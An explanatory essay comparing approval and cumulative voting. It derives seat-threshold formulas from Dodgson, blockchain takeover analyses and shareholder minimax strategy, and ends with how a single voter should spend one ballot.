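# Approval voting and cumulative voting: how each rule changes the power of voters with a fixed budget

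## What the two ballots allow and what a fixed budget means

Approval voting and cumulative voting both let a voter support more than one candidate. Under approval voting, she marks as many names as she likes, and each candidate she marks receives a full vote. Under cumulative voting, she has a fixed number of votes, or points, and divides them among the candidates however she wants, including giving them all to one. Under either rule, the candidates with the highest totals win. According to *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002), a handbook survey of electoral rules, several scientific societies have adopted approval voting, including the Mathematical Association of America and the American Statistical Association. Corporations have used cumulative voting to elect their boards, and a few American cities have used it to give minorities a seat on the council. More recently, some blockchains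 (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) have adopted one rule or the other to choose the committees that run them.

### A limit on each candidate, or a limit on the sum

In an example from *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023), a voter has 40 units of voting weight and two favourite candidates. Under approval voting, each favourite receives all 40. Under cumulative voting, the voter splits the 40 between them, such as 20 and 20, 25 and 15, or 40 and nothing.

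In symbols, let w be the voter's weight and x_j the support she gives to candidate j. An approval ballot requires that each x_j equal either 0 or w. There may also be a cap on the number of names. A cumulative ballot requires that no x_j be negative and that

x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m ≤ w,

where m is the number of candidates. So approval voting limits what each candidate can get from a voter, and cumulative voting limits what all of them can get together. Li and colleagues put the difference in terms of reuse. If an approval ballot has room for v names, a voter can use each unit of her weight up to v times, while a cumulative ballot lets her use it once. They call the effect of this reuse amplification. With v = 2, the 40 units become 80 units of support.

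Throughout, v is the number of candidates that one unit of weight can support at full value, n is the number of seats to fill, and k is the number of those seats that a group wants to win.

Unlike approval voting, cumulative voting lets voters express degrees of support. A voter who mildly likes a second candidate can give him 5 of her 40 units, while an approval ballot would give him all 40 or none. But those 5 units leave fewer for her favourite, whereas approving a second candidate takes no votes away from her favourite.

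### Other ballots on the same scale

Several older ballots differ from these two mainly in their value of v. Block voting gives each voter as many votes as there are seats, and she may give at most one to each candidate. With six seats she can support six candidates at full value, so v = n = 6. Limited voting keeps the ceiling of one vote per candidate but hands out fewer votes than there are seats, for instance four votes for six seats, which makes v = 4. At the bottom is the single non-transferable vote: one vote each, however many seats are open, and v = 1. ("Non-transferable" sets it apart from the single transferable vote, a ranked system in which unused votes pass to a voter's next choice.)

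Approval voting without a cap sits at the other end, where v is the number of candidates. It differs from block voting only in the value of v. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, pointed out that most American voting machines already had a setting for the maximum number of votes, because officials needed it for races with several seats. For a three-seat commission, they set it to three. They could run approval voting on the same machine by setting it to the number of candidates.

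Cumulative voting has v = 1, although it usually gives a voter one vote per open seat, as block voting (v = n) does. "Full value" means the most that a voter can give to one candidate. In a six-seat cumulative election that is six votes, and a voter who gives all six to one candidate has none left for anyone else. For any of these ballots, v equals the most votes a voter can cast in total divided by the most she can give to one candidate. That is 6/1 for block voting, 4/1 for the limited vote above, and 6/6 for cumulative voting.

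| Ballot | Most for one candidate | Most for all candidates together | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote | w | w | 1 |
| Cumulative voting | w | w, in any division | 1 |
| Limited voting | w | more than w, less than nw | between 1 and n |
| Block voting | w | nw | n |
| Approval voting with a cap | w | vw | the cap |
| Approval voting without a cap | w | mw | m |

The table doesn't show whether a voter may withhold some of her votes. Some block-voting rules require exactly n names, while others allow up to n. Only the latter permit bullet voting, which means supporting just one candidate when the ballot allows more. Gary Cox treated this as a separate feature in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (1990), which examined electoral systems by features including the number of votes per voter, whether voters can cumulate them, and whether voters can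 "partially abstain".

Approval voting always allows partial abstention. Myerson (1999) observes in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* that an approval voter may cast any ballot that would be valid under a rule with one vote, two votes, or any other fixed number short of the full list. She can therefore vote as if the rule gave her only one vote (v = 1), but she can't make her opponents do the same.

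### Why a group can treat cumulative voting as one vote each

Cumulative voting lets a single citizen split her support between candidates, while the single non-transferable vote does not. For a group, this difference almost disappears, because its members can vote for different candidates. If 40 citizens with one vote each want to give one candidate 25 votes and another 15, 25 of them can vote for the first and 15 for the second. One cumulative voter with 40 votes could produce the same totals.

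An owner of coins can do this without allies by opening more accounts. *Centralized Decentralization*, Jeong's (2023) lecture slides on blockchain elections, gives the example of a holder of 100 tokens under a rule of one vote per account. He gives two candidates 50 each by dividing the tokens between two accounts. This also explains why two sources can describe the blockchain TRON differently and both be right. Jeong lists it as a case of v = 1, while Li and colleagues describe its elections as cumulative voting with up to 30 names on a ballot. The 30 only limits how many ways a voter may split her weight.

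The single non-transferable vote requires more organisation than cumulative voting. Somebody has to tell each member of a group which candidate to vote for, and the group loses seats if too many members vote for the more popular one. Under cumulative voting with six votes each, every member of a group with two candidates can give three votes to each, which divides the group's votes evenly.

The argument extends to higher caps. Apart from rounding, a group with total weight W and a cap of v can give its candidates any totals, as long as no candidate gets more than W and the totals sum to no more than vW. For example, a group of 90 voters with a cap of two can give three candidates 60 votes each if 30 members support the first and second candidates, 30 the second and third, and 30 the first and third. When v = 1, the second condition implies the first, leaving only the cumulative limit on the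 sum.

### Whose budget it is

Here, a voting budget means all the voting weight that one person or group controls. The holder can be a citizen, a bloc of citizens, or an owner of shares or coins, and the same rule affects these holders differently.

An individual voter's budget is one ballot, equal to everyone else's. In a large election, one ballot will almost never decide a seat, so she cannot guarantee any result. She has to guess which close race her ballot might affect and vote accordingly.

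A bloc can pool its members' votes. Brams and Fishburn give an example of cumulative voting with 300 voters, six seats, and six votes per voter. A minority of one-third of the voters has 600 votes, and the majority has 1,200. The minority can give 300 votes to each of two candidates, or 200 to each of three. Under block voting, the minority still has 600 votes, but each member can give a candidate only one, so none of its candidates can get more than 100. If it wants to concentrate on one or two candidates, at least two-thirds of its votes cannot go to them. The majority gives 200 votes to each of its six candidates and wins every seat.

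A bloc also can't fully count on its budget, because nobody controls all of its votes. The leaders can instruct their supporters to vote for two candidates and no others, but Brams and Fishburn stress that the plan needs disciplined supporters and a reasonable estimate of how many there are.

An owner of shares or coins knows exactly how much voting weight she has and can divide it to the last unit. In a company with cumulative voting, a holder of 100 shares normally has 500 votes when five seats are open. In coin-weighted voting, a ballot's weight equals the number of coins the voter has locked up. The owner can also increase her budget by buying more shares or coins, while a citizen cannot lawfully buy more votes. Theories that treat a group as a single player with a fixed total therefore fit large owners best, and fit political blocs only to the extent that their members can coordinate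 their votes.

### One winner or several

How much the choice of rule matters also depends on the number of seats, n. With one seat, block voting and the single non-transferable vote both give each voter one vote, so they become ordinary plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Cumulative voting becomes nearly the same, because a voter could still split her points but would usually weaken her own side by doing so. Of the four rules, only approval voting still lets a voter give full support to two or more candidates.

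In the 1970 election for United States senator from New York, for example, the conservative James Buckley won under plurality with 39 percent, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split the rest, 37 percent to 24. Brams and Fishburn's *Approval Voting* (1978) cites an estimate that, with approval ballots, about 59 percent of voters would have approved of Goodell and about 55 percent each of Buckley and Ottinger. By that estimate, Goodell would have won instead of coming last. The three figures add up to 169 percent, so the average voter would have marked about 1.7 names, which is the simplest form of amplification.

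When an election fills several seats, a group of voters may be content with one, or it may need a majority or all of them. It therefore has to decide how many candidates to support as well as which ones. Under cumulative voting, each extra candidate it supports leaves fewer votes for the others.

### Where the two rules came from

Cumulative voting is the older rule, and it began in elections with several seats. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a history of colonial constitutions, traces its use in the Cape Colony to the Constitution Ordinance of 1852, which gave each elector for the upper house as many votes as there were members to elect and let him distribute them freely. English school boards adopted the rule after the Elementary Education Act of 1870. Under an official order in The Gazette, each voter could give all his votes to one candidate or spread them, and wrote the number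 of votes beside a name instead of the usual cross. Illinois adopted cumulative voting for its legislature and company boards in its constitution of 1870, and the rule has been used longest in company law.

Approval voting in its modern form came about a century later, out of frustration with single-winner elections, although Europeans had used similar methods in earlier centuries. A pamphlet now sold as Universal Workshop's *Approval Voting* dates from 1968 but was not printed until 1977. Weber proposed the rule as a graduate student at Cornell, after the New York Senate race and a mayoral election in Ithaca the next year. The Democrat won the Ithaca election with 29.1 percent to the Republican's 28.9. Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Peter Fishburn, a mathematician, supplied the theory in a 1978 paper. They compared approval voting with every other one-round ballot that asks voters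 to mark names without ranking them, and they assumed a single winner. They did not include cumulative voting because they studied only ballots that let a voter give each candidate at most one vote.

### If everyone can reuse votes, who gains?

Approval voting turns a voter's 40 units into 80 or 120 units of support, but it also multiplies her opponents' support, so it doesn't necessarily make her more powerful. Jeong asked students in a multiple-choice question whether an attacker who wants to control a committee needs more tokens, fewer tokens, or the same number if the cap v falls. The question is difficult because a lower cap seems to weaken an account but applies to all accounts. Li and colleagues first suggest that a smaller v would have made one real takeover harder, but then express doubt about the same question.

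The choice of rule can change how many seats each voter wins. Suppose there are two seats and two voters, one with 40 units and one with 30, and each has two candidates of her own. Under approval voting, each voter can give her full weight to both of her candidates, but this helps only the larger holder. Her candidates get 40 each, the smaller holder's get 30 each, and she wins both seats. Under cumulative voting, the smaller holder can put all 30 units on one candidate. To shut that candidate out, the larger holder would need to put more than 30 on each of two candidates, which takes more than 60 units. She has only 40, so each voter wins one seat.

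The effect can disappear when a seat is added. In another of Jeong's examples, there are three seats, and a defender with 100 tokens wants to stop an attacker from winning two of them. Ties go to the attacker. The defender needs two seats, so he backs two candidates. If v is 2 or 3, he gives each of them 100, and the attacker can match that on two candidates of his own with 100 tokens. If v is 1, the defender can give each only 50, and the attacker again needs 100 tokens, 50 for each of his two candidates. The cap therefore makes no difference in this example. Whether reuse helps a group, hurts it or does nothing depends on how many of the n seats the group is trying to win. Jeong wrote with blockchains in mind, but the abstract of the underlying paper, *Centralized Decentralization* (Jeong, 2020), extends the results to any setting in which voters elect several decision makers.

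## How large a share of the votes guarantees how many seats

In Jeong's three-seat example, the cap made no difference because the attacker wanted two seats and the defender needed two to stop him. The two numbers usually differ, and then the cap can matter a great deal.

Suppose an attacker with total weight A wants to win k of n seats, and defenders with total weight D want to prevent it. The terms come from blockchain takeovers, but the attacker could also be a minority party seeking one city council seat. Assume for now that each side acts as one, has its own candidates, knows both sides' total weight, and can divide its weight however it likes.

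### How each side should spread its weight

To stop an attacker who wants k of the n seats, the defenders must win n−k+1, which leaves only k−1. With five seats, they need two to stop an attacker who wants four, and all five to stop an attacker who wants one.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker's k-th strongest candidate gets more votes than the defenders' (n−k+1)-th strongest, because only one of them can win a seat. Extra votes for the attacker's stronger candidates don't help him, so he does best to support exactly k candidates equally. For the same reason, the defenders do best to support exactly n−k+1 candidates equally.

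Li and colleagues prove this by moving one unit of weight at a time. If an attacker with just enough weight takes a unit away from any of his k candidates, that candidate loses. If the defenders move a unit from one of their candidates to another, their weakest candidate becomes weaker, and the attacker needs less weight to win. Jeong finds that even spreading is the only equilibrium when v is no larger than either k or n−k+1. With a higher cap, a side can have votes left over, and it loses nothing by giving them to more of its own candidates.

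### The takeover ratio

How much support each candidate gets depends on amplification, the number of times each unit of weight is used. If a voter can approve at most v candidates, the attacker, who has k candidates to support, uses each unit min(v, k) times, the smaller of v and k. The defenders use each of their units min(v, n−k+1) times. Under cumulative voting, both sides use each unit once.

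Each of the attacker's candidates then receives A × min(v, k) / k votes, and each of the defenders' candidates receives D × min(v, n−k+1) / (n−k+1) votes. If ties go to the attacker, he wins his k seats when the first number is at least equal to the second.

This condition has a simpler form. The fraction min(v, k) / k always equals v / max(v, k): both are v/k when v is below k, and both are 1 otherwise. The defenders' fraction simplifies in the same way. The v on top then cancels from the two sides and leaves

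A / D ≥ max(k, v) / max(n−k+1, v).

Jeong calls the right-hand side the takeover resistance coefficient. A shorter name is the takeover ratio. It is the attacker's weight divided by the defenders' weight when the attacker has just enough to win k seats. A ratio of 2 means the attacker needs twice the defenders' weight.

Suppose a committee of nine can change its rules with seven votes. An attacker wants seven seats, and the defenders, who have 100 tokens, need three to block a change.

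- If v = 1, the defenders give 33⅓ to each of three candidates. The attacker must match that seven times, which takes 233⅓ tokens.
- If v = 3, the defenders can give all 100 to each of their three. The attacker needs 700 units of support, and he can use each token three times, so he again needs 233⅓ tokens.
- If v = 5, the defenders have no use for the two extra votes, but the attacker does. He now needs 700/5 = 140 tokens.
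- If v = 7 or more, he can give every token to all seven candidates, and 100 tokens are enough.

In the analyses by Jeong and by Li and colleagues, the defenders vote first and the attacker responds, since anyone can read the votes on a blockchain. The ratio would be the same with a secret ballot. An attacker above the ratio can spread his weight evenly over k candidates and win at least k seats whatever the defenders do. If he is below the ratio, the defenders can spread their weight evenly over n−k+1 candidates and prevent him from winning k seats, without knowing how he voted.

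### From a ratio to a share of the votes

For elections, a share of all the votes is usually more convenient than a ratio between two sides. An attacker with r times the defenders' weight has r/(1+r) of the total. Putting the takeover ratio in place of r gives

threshold share = max(k, v) / (max(k, v) + max(n−k+1, v)).

A coordinated group with more than this share is sure to win k seats. For a single seat (k = 1), the share is called the threshold of exclusion, because opponents cannot shut out a group that exceeds it.

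Under cumulative voting, v = 1, and the formula reduces to k/(n+1). On a board of five, guaranteeing one seat takes more than a sixth of the votes, two seats more than two-sixths, and so on up to five-sixths for the whole board. Under limited voting, the threshold for one seat is v/(v+n), which is 2/5 when there are three seats and each voter has two votes. Once v reaches n, as it does under block voting and approval voting without a cap, both maxima equal v and the threshold is one half for every k. A group with 51 percent can take all the seats, and a group with 49 percent is not guaranteed any.

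These thresholds are much older than blockchains. Charles Dodgson, in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), derived them while Parliament was arguing about how to redraw Britain's constituencies. Dodgson, an Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, asked how many electors a party needs to fill a given number of seats if each elector has v votes and may give a candidate only one. He started from the observation that a party is sure of k seats exactly when its opponents can't fill n−k+1. He then worked through four cases, depending on whether v exceeds k, n−k+1, both or neither:

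| Size of the cap | Threshold share |
|---|---|
| v at most k and at most n−k+1 | k / (n+1) |
| v above k, at most n−k+1 | v / (n−k+1+v) |
| v at most k, above n−k+1 | k / (k+v) |
| v above both | 1/2 |

Jeong's formula gives all four of Dodgson's cases in one line. According to McLean's chapter *Voting* (2019), Dodgson's mathematics of voting was neglected for about a century, until the economist Duncan Black and others rediscovered it. In *The central argument in Lewis Carroll's The Principles of Parliamentary Representation*, Black (1967) called Dodgson's model "unmatched in its logical rigour", but thought that some of its assumptions needed changing to bring it closer to real politics.

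Dodgson gave no separate formula for cumulative voting. He predicted that if electors had four votes each and could "lump" them, most would give all four to one candidate, and the result would be much the same as with one vote each. The threshold k/(n+1) doesn't depend on this prediction, because a party's supporters can divide their votes in any way that gives its k candidates equal totals.

### Exact ties

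At exactly the threshold, the weakest candidates on each side have equal totals, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Jeong and Li and colleagues give ties to the attacker, so reaching the threshold is enough. Dodgson requires a party to exceed the threshold, so his table has 51 percent where the formula gives one half, and 26 percent where it gives one quarter.

The formula in company law also adds one vote for this reason. To elect k directors, a shareholder needs S × k/(n+1) + 1 shares, where S is the number of shares voted and n is the number of directors to be elected. *An Unexpected Impasse* (2013), a post on California company law, applies the formula to a company with four directors and two shareholders, who own 60 shares and 40. The larger shareholder cannot be sure of electing a majority of the board, because three directors require 100 × 3/5 + 1 = 61 shares.

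With four votes per share, her 60 shares give her 240 votes, so she can give 80 to each of three candidates. The other shareholder's 40 shares give him 160 votes, or 80 for each of two candidates. Five candidates are then tied for four seats. If she held 61 shares and he held 39, she would be sure of three seats, because she could give each of her three candidates at least 81 votes while his two would have 78 each. An exact tie like this is very unlikely in a public election, but two owners with round numbers of shares may want to check for one before agreeing on the size of the board.

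### Sixty against forty on a board of five

With a fifth seat, the same two holdings no longer tie. Under approval voting without a cap, the larger group gives 60 votes to each of five candidates and the smaller group can give no candidate more than 40, so the larger group wins all five seats.

Under cumulative voting, the thresholds for one to five seats are 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7 and 83.3 percent. The larger group is past the threshold for three seats and the smaller group is past the threshold for two, so the result is 3–2. If the larger group tries for a fourth seat, it has to spread its 60 units over four candidates, 15 each, and the smaller group still wins two seats by putting 20 on each of two candidates.

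Caps in between produce results in between, but the change is uneven. With v = 2, the result is still 3–2. With v = 3, the larger group has 180 units of support and can give 45 to each of four candidates. The smaller group can't give any candidate more than 40, so the larger group wins 4–1. It can't win all five seats, because spreading 180 units over five candidates gives each only 36. With v = 4, the larger group has 240 units, enough to give 48 to each of five candidates and win every seat. The smaller group's share stays at 40 percent throughout, but it goes from two seats to none as the cap rises from two to four.

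The table gives the threshold shares, in percent, for boards of three, four and five. A group needs more than the share shown.

| Seats (n) | Cap (v) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (cumulative) | 25 | 50 | 75 | | |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 | | |
| 3 | 3 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | | |
| 4 | 1 (cumulative) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| 4 | 2 | 33.3 | 40 | 60 | 66.7 | |
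| 4 | 3 | 42.9 | 50 | 50 | 57.1 | |
| 4 | 4 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 5 | 1 (cumulative) | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 50 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 37.5 | 42.9 | 50 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 44.4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55.6 |
| 5 | 5 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The row for three seats and two votes applies to the "three-cornered constituencies" that Britain had in Dodgson's day. Dodgson objected that they made it too hard for a minority to win one seat and too easy for a majority to win all three. If each voter had one vote, a minority would need just over 25 percent of the voters to win a seat instead of 40, and a majority would need 75 percent to win all three instead of 60.

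The number of seats matters as well as the cap. Under cumulative voting, the threshold of exclusion falls from a half with one seat to a third with two, a quarter with three and a seventh with six. Dodgson's example was Birmingham, which was due to have six members. Local Conservatives feared that if the government split the borough into three two-seat districts, the Liberals could manipulate the voters to win all six seats. Dodgson calculated that with one vote per elector, the Liberals would need more than two-thirds of the vote in every district to do this. In a single six-seat district, 67 percent would win them only four seats, and they would need 86 percent to win all six. Under approval voting without a cap, more than half would have been enough under either arrangement.

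### Why a higher cap helps the side that needs more seats

When v rises from 1 to 2, both sides can use each unit of weight twice. As long as both have at least two candidates to support, both double their support and the balance between them stays the same. It shifts only when one side runs out of candidates worth giving the extra votes to.

That side is always the one that needs fewer seats. In the nine-seat committee, the defenders need three, so they gain nothing from a fourth vote. The attacker needs seven and benefits from every increase up to v = 7. After that, more votes help neither side, and the side with more weight wins.

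Jeong's corollary covers the three possibilities:

- If k is more than (n+1)/2, the takeover ratio starts at k/(n−k+1) and falls to 1 as v rises. A higher cap helps the attacker.
- If k is less than (n+1)/2, the ratio starts below 1 and rises to 1. A higher cap hurts the attacker.
- If k is exactly (n+1)/2, the ratio is 1 for every v.

A higher cap helps a group that seeks more than half the seats and hurts one that seeks fewer, except when the number of seats is odd and the group wants a bare majority. Winning three seats out of five, for example, requires half the votes under every cap in the table. The same exception applies to Jeong's three-seat example, in which the attacker wanted two seats. Jeong also asked students whether a lower cap makes a takeover more expensive. The share of votes needed can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on n and k.

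For caps in between, the extra share of electors a party needs for each additional seat can vary widely. Dodgson was struck by the case of six seats and three votes per elector. A party needs 34 percent of the electors for its first seat, four points more for the second and five more for the third. "Then comes the tug of war", he wrote of the fourth seat, which takes another fifteen points.

This is because a party with up to three candidates can give each of them its full support, so a second or third candidate takes nothing away from the first. Up to the third seat, the threshold rises only because the opponents have fewer seats to defend and can put more votes behind each of their candidates. To win a fourth seat, the party has to spread three votes per elector over four candidates, while its opponents need only three candidates and can fully support all of them. Under cumulative voting,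 each additional seat raises the threshold by one seventh.

### Protecting minorities and resisting takeovers

Swapping k and n−k+1 in the takeover ratio inverts the fraction, so the ratios for k seats and n−k+1 seats are reciprocals, and the two threshold shares add up to 100 percent. In the nine-seat committee with v = 1, an attacker needs 7/3 of the defenders' weight to win seven seats, which is a threshold share of 70 percent. A group that wants three seats needs 3/7 of its opponents' weight, a threshold share of 30 percent.

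Lowering the share of votes a small group needs to win some seats necessarily raises the share a large group needs to win nearly all of them. If a minority is strong enough to hold three of nine seats, its opponents are too weak to take seven. Dodgson wanted to leave fewer electors unrepresented and Jeong wanted to make a blockchain harder to capture, but they arrived at the same fractions. On a board of five, cumulative voting guarantees a seat to a minority of just over 17 percent, so a majority of 83 percent can't take every seat.

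This also limits one of Jeong's recommendations. He looks for the highest cap that keeps the takeover ratio at its maximum, to give voters as much freedom as possible without reducing security. For an attacker who needs more than half the seats, that cap is n−k+1. For the nine-seat committee it is three, and Jeong concludes that a strict rule of one vote per account is unnecessary.

That is right for an attacker who wants seven seats. But a small minority that wants one seat on the same committee needs 10 percent of the votes if v = 1, and 25 percent if v = 3. The share that a majority needs to take all nine seats falls from 90 percent to 75. A cap of three does no harm if the only concern is whether somebody can reach seven votes, but a cap of one is better if it also matters whether small groups are represented on the committee.

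### Glasser's minimax strategy for shareholders

Under cumulative voting, a shareholder who knows her share of the votes can work out how many seats she can be sure of, but she has to divide her votes correctly to get them. Glasser (1959), in *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting for Corporate Directors*, analysed this decision as a game in which each strategy is a way of dividing votes among a slate of candidates. Each division has a security level, the number of seats it wins even if the opponents respond in the most damaging way. A minimax strategy is a division with the highest security level.

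Suppose a shareholder has 37 of 100 shares and the board has five seats. She has 185 votes and everyone else together has 315.

| Candidates she supports | Votes for each | Her opponents' best reply | Seats she is sure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 63 for each of five | 1 |
| 2 | 92 or 93 | about 79 for each of four | 2 |
| 3 | 61 or 62 | 63 for each of five | 0 |

Two is the right number of candidates to support, because 37 percent is above the 33.3 percent threshold for two seats and below the 50 percent threshold for three. Supporting only one gives up a seat she could have won. Supporting three is far worse, because all three can lose by a vote or two. Likewise, the one-third minority in Brams and Fishburn's six-seat example is sure of only two seats, not three.

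Glasser showed that minimax strategies matched the voting rules already common in books on business organisation. Practitioners had found these rules without game theory, and Glasser explained that they are right in the sense that they give the best guarantee. A shareholder who expects her opponents to make mistakes may do better with a bolder division of her votes, but she risks losing seats that were safe.

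### More than two groups, and uncertain totals

The formula assumes that all of a group's opponents work together. If they don't, the group's guarantee still holds, because opponents acting separately can't do anything they couldn't do together. But the group may need much less than the threshold share. Suppose three parties with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the voters contest five seats under block voting, and each party's voters support its full slate. The largest party wins all five seats, although the threshold for even one is 50 percent.

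The two smaller parties could beat the largest party if they agreed on a joint slate of five. Approval voting without a cap makes this easier, since each party's voters can approve the other party's candidates as well as all their own. All ten candidates would then have 60 percent approval. The two parties would still have to settle which five win, but the largest party would get no seats. Under cumulative voting, a party that gave votes to an ally's candidates would have fewer left for its own.

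The formula also assumes that every candidate belongs to one side. With approval ballots, some of the majority's voters may approve of a minority candidate because they like her, and she may then win with a core of supporters well below the threshold. The threshold is the share of votes that guarantees a group seats even if its opponents are hostile.

Another assumption is that both sides know how many votes will be cast, but nobody knows this until the poll closes. In Dodgson's example of a single-seat district with 10,001 electors, a candidate needs 5,001 committed supporters to be certain of winning before the election, but 4,001 are enough if only 8,001 people vote. Similarly, the company formula counts only the shares voted, so when some shareholders are absent, the others need fewer shares to secure a seat. A group well above one threshold and well below the next can tolerate some uncertainty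 about its share, but a group close to a threshold has to decide how many candidates to support without knowing whether its final share will be above or below that threshold.

### Groups that do not coordinate

Full coordination is the assumption furthest from how people vote. To reach the threshold, a group must support the right number of candidates and give them equal totals. Party organisations come close to this in some elections. In *Limited Voting for More Diversity?*, Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi studied a company that elects its council by limited voting. Assuming that parties send voting instructions to their supporters, they found that limited voting can produce a more diverse council than basic approval voting. This fits the thresholds, since a lower cap lets smaller groups win seats.

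Without instructions, many voters don't use all their votes. On the EOSIO and Steem blockchains, a voter can choose up to 30 candidates, and each receives the voter's full weight. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of EOSIO's voters chose fewer than five candidates and that more than half of Steem's consistently chose fewer than three. These voters get only part of the amplification in the formula, while an attacker who owns all the coins he votes with can get all of it by using every vote.

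Li and colleagues therefore also calculate what an attacker needs if the other voters vote as usual. He only has to beat the candidate currently in place n−k+1. If that candidate has p votes, the attacker needs k × p / min(v, k).

Suppose an attacker wants three of five seats under cumulative voting, and the other voters have 60 units of weight. If the others coordinate, they put 20 units on each of three candidates, and the attacker needs 60 units. If they each vote by preference, their candidates might get 30, 15, 8, 5 and 2 units. The attacker then needs only 8 units on each of three candidates, or 24 in total. That gives him control of the board with 29 percent of the 84 units cast, compared with the threshold share of 50 percent. In this example, the others lose more than half of their protection because they put too much weight on one favourite and divide the rest among too many candidates.

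Dodgson proposed to solve the problem by having candidates coordinate, rather than voters. Each elector would have one vote, which would become the "absolute property" of the candidate who received it. After the count, candidates could pool their votes and fill as many seats as the combined total entitled them to.

In Dodgson's example, 60,001 people elect five members, so one seat requires 10,001 votes, two require 20,001 and three require 30,001. Four "red" candidates have 37,001 votes together and three "blue" candidates have 23,000. If the candidates of each color pool their votes, the reds can fill three seats and the blues two. A simple count of Dodgson's individual totals gives the same result. But suppose 29,000 of the red votes had gone to one popular candidate and the other three had shared the remaining 8,001. In a simple count, all three blues would then win, along with only two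 reds. With pooling, the reds would still win three seats because their combined votes pass the threshold, and nobody would have to tell voters how to spread their votes.

### Weight that comes in lumps

The even split can be awkward even for a group that agrees on everything. Li and colleagues consider a group that wants to support seven candidates when each ballot can name at most five. To treat the candidates equally, the group has to divide its weight among seven accounts, each supporting a different set of five. Each candidate then appears on five of the seven ballots and gets 50 units if each account has 10. A single owner can program this, but volunteers following instructions on a website probably can't carry it out.

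A simpler plan uses only two pools of voters, one for the first five names and one for the remaining two plus three repeats. The weakest candidates then appear in only one pool and get 35 units instead of 50. If both sides use simple pools, the takeover ratio becomes k/v divided by (n−k+1)/v, with each rounded up before dividing. For the nine-seat committee with a cap of five, that is 2/1 instead of 7/5. The attacker now needs twice the defenders' weight, or two-thirds of the total, because he needs two pools while the defenders can fit their three names on one ballot. The rounding helps the defenders here, so simple pools do not always favour the attacker.

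A similar problem arises in very small electorates because votes can't be split into fractions. Suppose a company has five shares and seven directors, and each share carries seven votes. A shareholder with two shares has 40 percent of the votes, more than the 37.5 percent that the formula requires for three seats. But she has to divide her 14 votes into 5, 5 and 4, while her opponents can divide their 21 into 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Her third candidate then ties with four of theirs for the last four seats, so she might win only two. With 500 shares in the same proportions, she could win all three seats by giving each of her candidates at least 466 votes, because her opponents could give each of five candidates no more than 420.

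## How to use one ballot when a single candidate wins

A citizen with one ballot has to consider which close races it might decide and how much she cares about each, whereas a shareholder with 37 percent of the votes can plan around the seats she is sure of winning.

### What a point is worth

Let u_x be the value the voter places on a win by candidate x, and let p_xy be the pivot probability of x and y, the chance that these two are so close that one more vote decides between them. A point for x could help him against any of his rivals, so its value is a sum over all rivals y:

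value of a point for x = Σ p_xy × (u_x − u_y).

Each rival she likes less than x raises the sum, and each rival she likes more lowers it.

Suppose a voter values a win by A at 10, by B at 7 and by C at 0, and the polls show A well behind. She thinks that if any race is close, the chance is 0.8 that it is between B and C, 0.1 that it is between A and B, and 0.1 that it is between A and C. The chance of any close race is tiny, but she can ignore it because it scales the value of each possible vote equally.

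| Candidate | Calculation | Value of a point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × (10 − 7) + 0.1 × (10 − 0) | 1.3 |
| B | 0.1 × (7 − 10) + 0.8 × (7 − 0) | 5.3 |
| C | 0.1 × (0 − 10) + 0.8 × (0 − 7) | −6.6 |

Under approval voting, she can decide on each candidate separately. She supports everyone with a positive value, here A and B, and her ballot is worth 6.6. Under cumulative voting with ten points, each point she gives to A instead of B lowers her ballot's value by 5.3 − 1.3 = 4. Ten points for A are worth 13, five for each are worth 33, and ten for B are worth 53. She therefore gives all ten points to B and none to A, her favourite, just as she would give B her single vote under plurality.

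An approval voter never has a reason to leave her favourite off her ballot. She likes no rival better, so no term in the favourite's sum is negative. Likewise, a point for her least-liked candidate can't help her. Brams and Fishburn proved this without probabilities. If A is her favourite, an approval ballot for A and B dominates one for B alone, because it never gives her a worse result and sometimes gives her a better one. Under plurality, she can't vote for both, and her best vote may be for B.

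With three candidates, an approval voter only has to decide whether to approve her second choice. This voter should approve B if 7 × p_BC is greater than 3 × p_AB, which means a close race between B and C is more than three-sevenths as likely as one between A and B. If she instead assigns a probability of 0.8 to a close race between A and B and 0.1 to each of the other two, a point for B is worth −1.7, so she votes for A alone under either rule.

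If she doesn't know which races will be close, she can treat them all as equally likely to be. A point for a candidate then helps her only if she likes him better than the average candidate. Here the average is 5.7, so she approves A and B, while a cumulative voter puts everything on A. Weber calls this sincere voting. For a large electorate and three candidates, with voters' valuations drawn at random from a uniform distribution, he calculated that sincere approval voting achieves 87.5 percent of the greatest possible gain over picking a winner by lot, compared with 75 percent for plurality.

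### Why the best ballot is an extreme one

With other numbers, the cumulative voter would still do best by giving every point to one candidate. A ballot's value is the sum, over all candidates, of the points each receives times the value of a point for that candidate. Moving points to a candidate for whom each point is worth more therefore always raises the total. Splitting the points is equally good only if two candidates tie for the highest value.

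Nuñez and Laslier (2014) generalized this result in *Preference intensity representation*. They call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between candidates and is not an average of other permitted ballots. With two points and three candidates, the cumulative ballot (1, 1, 0) is the average of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Its value (6.6 in the example) is therefore the average of theirs (2.6 and 10.6), so it can't exceed both. The only extremal cumulative ballots give every point to one candidate, which makes them scaled-up plurality ballots.

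The same argument applies to graded voting, in which a voter gives each candidate a grade, such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. An honest ballot of 10, 7 and 0 is worth 50.1 to the voter in the example, but she can raise that value to 66 by also giving B a 10. The extremal ballots use only the top and bottom grades, so they are approval ballots.

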